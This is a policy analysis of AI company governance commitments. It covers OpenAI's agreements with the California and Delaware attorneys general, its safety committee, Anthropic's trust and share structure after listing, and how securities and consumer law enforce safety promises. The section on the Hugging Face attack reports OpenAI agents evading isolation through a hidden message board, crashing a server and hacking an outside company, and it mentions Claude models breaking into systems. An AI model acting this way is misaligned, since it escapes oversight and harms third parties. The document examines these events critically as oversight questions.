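In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's non-profit dated 27 October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information (California Department of Justice, 2025). In return, OpenAI accepted terms on who controls the new public benefit corporation and how its directors make decisions.

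Not For Private Gain considers paragraph 8 the most important concession. It requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If OpenAI's safety staff wanted to hold a model back for three months at a cost of $3 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore them. A shareholder who sued over the lost sales would therefore be objecting to conduct the charter requires.

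The rule excludes profit as a reason for a decision, but not speed. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that OpenAI needs revenue to do so. The director could then consider the $3 billion for the sake of the mission. It would be very hard to prove in court that the director had been thinking about shareholders instead.

Under paragraph 13, the PBC must provide, free of charge, whatever staff, research and models the non-profit reasonably requires for its mission. Few charities have a right like this over a company of OpenAI's size. If the PBC and the non-profit disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.

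Two closing paragraphs make the agreement much stronger than a safety framework. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent to end the agreement. OpenAI therefore can't escape its commitments through a unilateral amendment, which is how Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The state also doesn't need to show that it was injured, a requirement that made it difficult for almost anyone else to enforce OpenAI's earlier promises.

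### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after news broke that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led the committee, including Altman, the chief executive. He therefore helped lead the review of his own company's safety decisions, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

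The memorandum describes a stronger committee that belongs to the non-profit. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other committee members are not barred from the PBC's board, so PBC directors can still make up most of the committee.

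Under paragraph 11, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is acceptable under the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore block a release if OpenAI interprets its own framework too leniently, as it arguably did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Kolter gave some evidence that the committee uses its power. Testifying in the Musk trial in May 2026, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The two requests may predate the memorandum, since the committee is older. It is hard to tell whether the committee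 has ever imposed a significant burden on OpenAI without knowing which models Kolter meant or how long the delays were.

### Where the agreement could give way

The non-profit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, whose holder alone can appoint the PBC's directors. Under paragraph 2, control lasts "so long as" the non-profit holds these shares. The non-profit's board decides whether to give them up, and the agreement doesn't forbid it from doing so. If the board gave them up, the non-profit would also lose its veto over a sale of the company, a change of mission or the creation of new voting shares. Most of the non-profit's board members also sit on the PBC's board, but they are unlikely to surrender the shares casually because they would still owe a duty to the charity, and the state could sue them for breaching it.

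Paragraph 2 also gives the non-profit the "sole" power to appoint directors, but omits "sole" from its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the non-profit voted a 26% stake against a removal, it would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to pass. That fraction falls each time OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes the non-profit's stake.

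The state gets advance notice of the biggest changes but can't veto them. Under paragraph 19, the non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move out of California. The notice period doesn't start until the state has all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the non-profit's expense. If it objects, it has to use its general powers over charities and persuade a judge. Three weeks is a short time for this, given that Attorney General Bonta's office spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's restructuring plans, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

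Bonta also announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Paragraph 1 is less firm, because it makes the headquarters' location subject to the directors' duties and the board's ability to advance the mission. If the directors decided that moving to Texas would better serve the mission, they could argue that they were free to do so after giving notice.

Another weak point is paragraph 15, which requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent. They can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship that might compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the board judges its own members. In September 2026, Altman was the only manager among the nine directors, so the other eight were independent if the test only excludes employees and managers. But Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the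 nine, including Altman. For instance, chair Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run companies that build on OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that buy from it. If all these ties counted, only three directors would be independent and OpenAI would be in breach. Some of the ties probably shouldn't count, since many American companies buy something from OpenAI, but the agreement lets the board decide that none of them count.

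The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", the phrase that determines when directors must ignore profit and when the committee must approve. The phrase clearly covers a decision to release a model that can automate cyberattacks, but it is less obvious whether it covers a contract with the Pentagon, lobbying against a safety law, or the pace of a training run. Paragraph 8 covers everything the committee decides, so the committee may be able to bring a borderline issue under the rule by taking it up. But the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the non-profit and the PBC, neither of which is public. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, so the state may know what the phrase means in practice.

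OpenAI's mission statement has also become vaguer. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from it when the company restructured, leaving only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. This doesn't breach paragraph 3, which defines the mission by reference to the non-profit's certificate of incorporation. But directors who must consider only the mission have a little more freedom if the version they usually read doesn't mention safety.

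The agreement specifies no penalty for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to do what it promised, which works well for a duty such as appointing a director. But if directors allow the release of a dangerous model for the wrong reasons, an order can't undo the harm. The agreement's terms apply only to the state and the non-profit, so others, such as employees, donors and campaigners, can complain to the attorney general but can't enforce anything themselves.

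The PBC itself is not a party to the agreement, although it runs the business and many of the terms describe what it will do. The state is relying on the non-profit to make the PBC comply. The two sides can also change the agreement if they both want to, and Bonta's successors may be less interested in OpenAI or may want something else from it.

### Delaware's statement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025. She made it conditional on nearly the same commitments as California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These include the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of major changes in governance. Not For Private Gain matches 18 of California's 20 concessions to a paragraph in Delaware's statement. The two exceptions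 are the promise to keep the headquarters in California and the paragraph on the non-profit's charitable assets there.

OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what its directors owe the charity. Under that law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities and can go to court on their behalf. Her office says the non-profit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

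Having two agreements also makes renegotiation harder. If one attorney general agreed to relax a term, OpenAI would still be bound by the same term in its agreement with the other. However, each attorney general could assume that the other is monitoring OpenAI's compliance.

### Twenty concessions, no proven breach

Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the two groups behind Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, rated OpenAI's compliance with each concession. They are not neutral, having called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" in November 2025, though they considered it much better than the company's first plan. That makes it more significant that they didn't rate OpenAI as simply noncompliant on any concession.

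| Rating | Number | What the concessions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters; control through Class N shares; unchanged mission; publishing the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Non-profit directors' duties; charitable assets; approval of major changes; the committee's place in the non-profit; its chair's role and access; meetings with the states; 21 days' notice; directors' training |
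| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the non-profit; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and three independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the non-profit; the annual public report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody has seen evidence of a breach. For example, the states are supposed to meet senior PBC staff every quarter, but nothing about the meetings is public. Bonta's office knows whether they happened, so the lack of public information does not necessarily mean the state lacks it too.

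The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" are weaker accusations than they sound. On the mission-only rule, the reviewers accept that the charter contains the required provision but question whether the company follows it, citing the year's security incidents. Those incidents show that something went badly wrong at OpenAI, but not what the directors were considering or whether they were involved at all.

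The reviewers point out that the non-profit has no chief executive and no known staff to oversee the PBC. The non-profit made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists appointments for life sciences, AI resilience, philanthropy, finance and operations, but none for supervising the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". His testimony is worrying because the non-profit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the PBC on safety. But paragraph 13 obliges the PBC to supply what the non-profit reasonably requires. If the non-profit's board never decided that it needed oversight staff, the PBC has probably not broken the agreement, and the better complaint is that the non-profit's directors are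 neglecting their duties.

A breach of the independence requirement is close to impossible to prove because the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation decides which directors count as independent. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing which directors it considers independent and why.

The remaining ratings also depend partly on loose wording. OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers, so it can satisfy the text with measures that don't work very well. The reviewers found no public confirmation that the three committees exist. In July, however, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Vince would chair one of them, the audit committee. Only independent directors may sit on it, so OpenAI presumably doesn't think his bank's business with the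 company compromises his independence.

The review is therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI is secretive than that it has broken its promises. OpenAI has visibly kept five of the twenty concessions. To check most of the others, an outsider would need a contract, meeting minutes or a list of names that OpenAI hasn't published.

### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of this arrangement. Not For Private Gain's chronology shows several points at which the committee could have stepped in:

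- *12 May:* OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, start using an improvised message board.
- *27 June:* Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- *4 July:* The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and resumes its cyber evaluations three days later.
- *The following weekend:* The agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI takes about a week to realise that its models are responsible.

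As of September, there was no public evidence that anyone had told the committee about any of this before the attack. If nobody did, the committee didn't know it needed to use its powers, and the remedy is a duty to report incidents to it. If somebody did and the committee let the tests go on, the problem was its judgment, and the remedy is expert staff or different members. Part-time directors could easily fail in either way.

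After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an account of TechCrunch's reporting, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September. According to the same account, the committee has the final say over releases such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had started rolling out the week before. The committee presumably approved Astra, or at least chose not to stop it, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but nobody has published its reasons.

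The committee's most concrete power is to halt a release, but in this incident the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee also oversees "model development", and its power to require mitigation measures could be read to cover a test or a training run, but the memorandum doesn't mention stopping either one. When Bonta and Jennings negotiated in 2025, the usual worry was that a company would put a dangerous product on the market.

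Paragraph 8 has a similar limit, because it binds the PBC's directors and the committee but not the employees who restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Those employees could have put speed before safety without anyone breaching the agreement, as long as the directors weren't involved. In 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked the states to require written records of the committee's decisions, made at the time of each decision. Such records would have let at least the attorneys general answer most of these questions.

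### One year on

OpenAI met the first dated obligation in the agreement. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. He counts as the second director, after Kolter, to serve only the non-profit, because he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano is a strong choice on the merits. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. When he joined, he also openly criticized the industry, including OpenAI. He wrote that there was a significant risk of irreversibly losing control over AI in the near term, and that the industry was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

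The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the anniversary, concedes that the appointment met the minimum but says it missed the intent, because nine of the non-profit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. This is a criticism of what the attorneys general asked for. California's wording is open to some argument, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" who will serve only on the non-profit's board. That could mean someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's, which would have reduced the overlap instead of just adding a person. Delaware's version calls only for two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano clearly satisfies that.

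The agreement requires the PBC to provide resources that the non-profit reasonably needs, but doesn't mention staff for the committee in particular. The report card also claims that the agreement requires the non-profit to staff and resource the committee properly, which goes further than the text.

The PBC's first public report on its progress towards the mission was also due around the anniversary. By early December there was no clear sign that OpenAI had published one. It might not be late, because paragraph 17 calls for reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first. Not For Private Gain had expected it around October, but OpenAI could argue that any date in 2026 is soon enough, or perhaps that the first report should come out after the full year it covers. By contrast, the duty to appoint a director had a deadline, and OpenAI met it early.

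### California goes to court

Before California responded to the Hugging Face attack, the Attorneys General of 15 other states (2026), including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI had let an experimental model loose "without reasonable controls or oversight". None of those states had an agreement with OpenAI. California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

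On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, the court the memorandum names for disputes. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement by Bonta that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation.

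OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The court had not ruled on the allegations by early December.

According to these reports, the suit rests on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. None of them mentions the memorandum as a ground, which would be strange if the agreement were as powerful as Bonta suggested in 2025. A plausible explanation is that the memorandum is harder to enforce. Under paragraph 8, the state would have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking about, whereas a nuisance claim requires it to show that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public. As evidence of that danger, it has the hacking of a company and OpenAI's own incident reports. The Unfair Competition Law also carries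 penalties, which the memorandum lacks.

The agreement may still have helped by giving Bonta's office regular meetings with the company and a reason to keep monitoring it. The lawsuit could help enforce the agreement, because the state can now demand internal documents that may show what the committee knew in June and July. Reports of the case mention no similar step by Delaware.

### A promise to stop competing

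The principles that both states wanted OpenAI to keep include an unusual promise from its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders worried that the final stage of development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

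The promise to use the Charter's principles is legally weak. California's paragraph 4 requires the PBC only to publish the Charter, which it describes as containing the principles the PBC will use. Delaware's summary is firmer and describes the PBC as using those principles to carry out the mission. Neither makes the promise a company rule. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the promise would bind the PBC only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI hasn't done.

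The main problem is that nobody can establish when the duty begins, and a stronger legal form wouldn't solve it. The typical trigger the Charter suggests is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. Someone would have to estimate that chance from a rival's secret research, using a definition of AGI that even OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't agree on when billions of dollars depended on it. They would also have to decide whether the rival is ahead and safety-conscious enough.

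Anthropic is the obvious candidate. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't safety-conscious, since Claude models also broke into other organisations' systems, that its values are different, or that it isn't as close to AGI as it looks. OpenAI's easiest answer is that it will build AGI first. Altman said in an interview in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. As long as OpenAI's leaders believe something like this, no other project can, in their view, come close "before" OpenAI does. They may be sincere, because people who run a leading AI company tend to think it will win.

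Outsiders would also be unable to see a breach, because OpenAI's staff would carry on training their next model just as they had before the duty took effect. By contrast, anyone could check the list of board members on 28 October to see whether OpenAI had met its obligation on the second director.

OpenAI could make the promise easier to test without giving up much control. The Safety and Security Committee could assess once a year whether any rival meets the conditions, and publish its criteria and answer. An outside evaluator such as METR could help. METR already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, although its confidentiality terms would presumably stop it from telling one company about the other's progress. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025, and again in September 2026, to explain how it would carry out the promise. The Charter is still on the company's website,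 but OpenAI has given little indication of what it would do if another lab got close.

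## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic relies on a private trust that elects most of its directors, rather than on a parent charity like OpenAI's. When the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the trust kept that power, but the seven co-founders gained a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. Investors gained a right to sue if the prospectus had misled them, including about safety.

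### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its board. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and carries no vote on most matters. This share lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who fill a majority of the authorised seats, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus dated two days before trading began.

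The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, was one of the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither Anthropic's managers nor its investors formally pick them. However, outsiders cannot easily replace trustees who have become complacent.

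According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them (loops infers by elimination that Liddell's was a trust seat), and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

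The vacancy left the trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust had therefore lost its working majority without any change to the rules. The same could happen under the prospectus, which gives the trust a majority of the authorised seats, whether or not they are filled.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to rely on its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it also can't stop the release of a model on its own. Once elected, the directors owe their duties to the company and don't take instructions from the trust. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could make their case to the board, but their only strong remedy would be to replace board members.

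In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its appointees' backgrounds partly support this view. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell worked in the Trump White House. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. People who have run large organisations may be better than researchers at noticing when managers are avoiding a question, but neither committee member's main expertise is AI.

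### Removing the trust's powers before the listing

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed, so the trustees could block the conversion. loops found nothing else in the certificate that let shareholders override them.

The trust also had its own agreement, which could contain another way to change the trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't publish how large those supermajorities had to be, and the agreement was still not public in early October 2026.

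Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power for the period before November 2025. This figure is tentative because it comes from an automated check that rated the claim only partly correct. According to the check, reaching 75% was one of two routes, and the count excluded some non-voting shares. The other route involved majorities of the founders' and preferred shares.

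Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder at the end of September, or about 1.7 billion in total, including some options. That was probably around a tenth of the company. If changing the trust required 75% of the vote, and votes roughly followed shares, the founders could not have blocked a change by themselves. Without the founders, outside investors and employees could have reached 75% only if nearly all of them had agreed. The trust's independence therefore depended partly on investors being too divided or too content to act against it.

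### Who can overrule it now

Anthropic went public with five classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but normally no vote, and mostly belong to business partners such as Google and Amazon. The trust keeps its Class T share. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on "certain limited matters".

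The founders jointly hold one Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder still in the arrangement has one vote on how to use the share, so if Founder LLC decides by simple majority, four of the seven could control it. In September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the founders would keep this power as long as three of them retained a minimum number of shares.

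Anthropic (2026) set the offering price at $83 a share. At that price, the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing would imply about 18 billion shares, which can be used to roughly estimate each shareholder's stake.

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC's Class F share | 0% | 50.1% |
| The founders' own Class A shares | about 9% | about 5% |
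| Buyers in the public offering | about 6% | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 84% | about 42% |

The table treats Class N shares as if they could vote, so it somewhat understates the votes of the Class A holders, including the founders. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Even without these additions, the founders can defeat all other shareholders combined in any general vote, including elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

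They still can't use this majority to elect the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, removing the trust's powers now depends on the support of at least some of the founders, acting through Founder LLC, and of the employees who hold Class E shares, rather than on the support of outside investors.

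The trustees' consent is probably not required to amend or end the trust, but the size of the majority needed to do so without it is unclear. The summary on the prospectus's cover doesn't give a threshold or indicate whether Class A shareholders have a vote on the matter. It refers readers to later sections on governance and capital stock.

The change protects the trust better against investors who want higher profits, but less well against Anthropic's own leaders, whom a safety trust most needs to be able to restrain. Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but the trust is most necessary if they are not, and it would then have to act against the group with the most votes.

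Much then depends on the employees. Mowshowitz reports that their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to employees who have shown they care about more than their own wealth, although a higher share price also gives their charities more money. The staff revolt that restored Altman at OpenAI in 2023 is a discouraging precedent. If Anthropic's trust removed Amodei, a similar alliance of leaders and staff could be even more powerful, because it could vote as well as threaten to resign.

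The balance of power will change when enough founders leave. The Class E and Class F shares will then disappear, and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but he thinks this will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, many of the decisions the trust was created for will be made before it has the most power.

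Anthropic has even planned for the Class T share to be eliminated, "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but that would be a much weaker protection because the purpose itself provides no way to replace a director who ignores it.

### What investors can now sue over

Listing made it easier for shareholders to enforce that purpose. Before, they needed a 2% stake to sue, which would be worth about $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. In a listed company, a $2 million stake is enough. That is about 24,100 shares at $83 each, which a small fund or a group of wealthy critics could buy. They would still find it hard to win, because Delaware law protects informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would approve their decision.

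A claim under securities law is more practical. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose the prospectus had falsely stated that no single employee could copy Anthropic's model weights, and the shares fell to $50 after someone stole the weights. Each buyer could claim up to $33 a share. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering totaled 1.127 billion shares, so the claims could reach $37 billion. The real sum would be lower, because buyers can't recover any part of the fall that Anthropic shows had other causes. But even a small fraction of $37 billion would far exceed SB 53's maximum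 fine of $1 million per violation, so the company has much more to lose if someone exposes a false claim.

Directors and underwriters are also liable if the company's claims are false, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The directors whom the trust elected therefore have a personal interest in checking the safety statements, as do the banks that sold the shares, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

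Investors can also sue over reports, speeches and blog posts made after the offering, under the general rule against securities fraud, but they have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can bring a case without showing that any investor lost money. In 2024 it fined two small investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI.

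### Where securities law stops

Courts usually treat vague promises as statements that no reasonable investor would rely on. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders, who argued that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The court considered such codes inherently aspirational. Courts would probably treat Anthropic's statement that it is committed to the responsible development of AI the same way.

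Specific claims about safety are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy sued over its statements about its safety record, including its accident rates. A judge let the case proceed, and the case settled for $265 million. An AI company that publishes the results of its security tests, or says certain controls are already in place, is closer to Massey than to Hewlett-Packard.

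A company can also protect itself by disclosing that it may change its policies. If Anthropic openly drops a goal from its safety roadmap next year, investors can hardly argue that it broke a promise, because it never presented the goals as firm commitments. They would have a better case if Anthropic claimed to be meeting a goal when it wasn't. Securities law is therefore of little use against an open amendment, such as the one that removed the duty to pause, but it can apply when a company hides its failure to meet a commitment. It may also apply when a company privately weakens what a commitment means but keeps describing it in the same words.

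Risk warnings give the company similar protection. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong. Citing real incidents was candid and prudent, because courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility.

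The most serious limit is that investors can recover only their own financial losses. If Anthropic lied about having a safeguard and thousands of people were hurt because it was missing, but the share price did not fall, shareholders would have no damages to claim. The victims could not sue under these laws either, because they had not bought shares. A catastrophe large enough to destroy the company would leave little money to pay anyone.

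In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. This criticism applies more to the law than to Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares. Still, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the threat of lawsuits may have had the same unwelcome effect as SB 53, which rewards companies for promising less.

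### More disclosure, more pressure

The case for the listing is that Anthropic must now disclose much more to outsiders. A month before trading began, loops still had to work out the board's structure from the certificate of incorporation and guess what the private agreements contained. The prospectus has since described the five share classes and the founders' voting power. As a public company, Anthropic must also report regularly and correct misleading statements, whether or not its leaders want to. Federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report securities fraud.

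Anthropic has also warned shareholders that pursuing its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it told them that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from their own. An investor who sues over a postponed model will have to explain why the warning about delays wasn't enough.

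In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty could make some investors discount the stock. Any discount is hard to see in the price. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and a day later it priced 980 million at $83. The shares might have sold for even more without the trust, but it evidently didn't deter investors.

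Critics of the listing worry about pressure for returns. Outside shareholders can't apply much of it by voting, since the founders would outvote them. The company's contracts are a stronger source of pressure. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, counts about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs to keep growing quickly to cover these agreements and its other expenses.

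Anthropic's business plan adds to this pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads the filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, apart from letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks suggests that this reading was too pessimistic. But a long pause would be harder to explain than a short one to shareholders who have been told that the company's survival depends on speed.

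The listing also made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its own share sales in the offering raised roughly $92 billion more before fees. Together, these sums could cover more than three years of the cloud bills, even at the higher annual figure. Anthropic can afford to hold a model back for several months, but the founders would have to accept slower growth, or the trust's directors would have to insist on it.

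## What deters companies from weakening their commitments

Securities law protects people who bought shares. Anyone else who relied on an AI company's promise needs a regulator to act for them, or staff, customers and journalists to put pressure on the company if it breaks the promise. US regulators spent much of 2026 investigating the leading companies, but none is known to have penalised any of them for abandoning a safety commitment. Public pressure has changed companies' behaviour several times, mostly when they had little to lose by changing.

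### Safety promises under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In an enforcement statement that draws on its 1983 policy, the FTC (2016) sets out what makes a practice deceptive:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people.
- Those people are consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances.
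- The point is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or buy.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

If Larkspur, the imaginary lab, told hospitals on its sales page that an outside auditor tests every model when none does, the FTC would have a good case, because hospitals would care about this. The FTC's 1983 policy lists "failure to perform promised services" among practices it has found deceptive.

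If Larkspur's safety framework promised to stop training any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and Larkspur kept training one that could, the breach would be more serious but the legal case would be weaker. As under securities law, the claim is strongest if Larkspur never meant to keep the promise or still says it is following it, and weak if Larkspur openly deletes the promise before continuing. The framework's readers are also mostly researchers, officials and journalists. Few customers choose a chatbot because of what its maker would do with a later model, and the people with the most to lose from a biological weapon may never have used the product.

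Larkspur could also argue that its framework isn't advertising. The 2016 statement covers only commercial speech, and a document written for governments and the public might not qualify.

*Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a legal commentary, expects the FTC to find ways to enforce these commitments. It notes that the agency considers the overall message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", and has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies. The comparison is a good one because hardly anyone reads either privacy policies or AI commitments. The FTC has also warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

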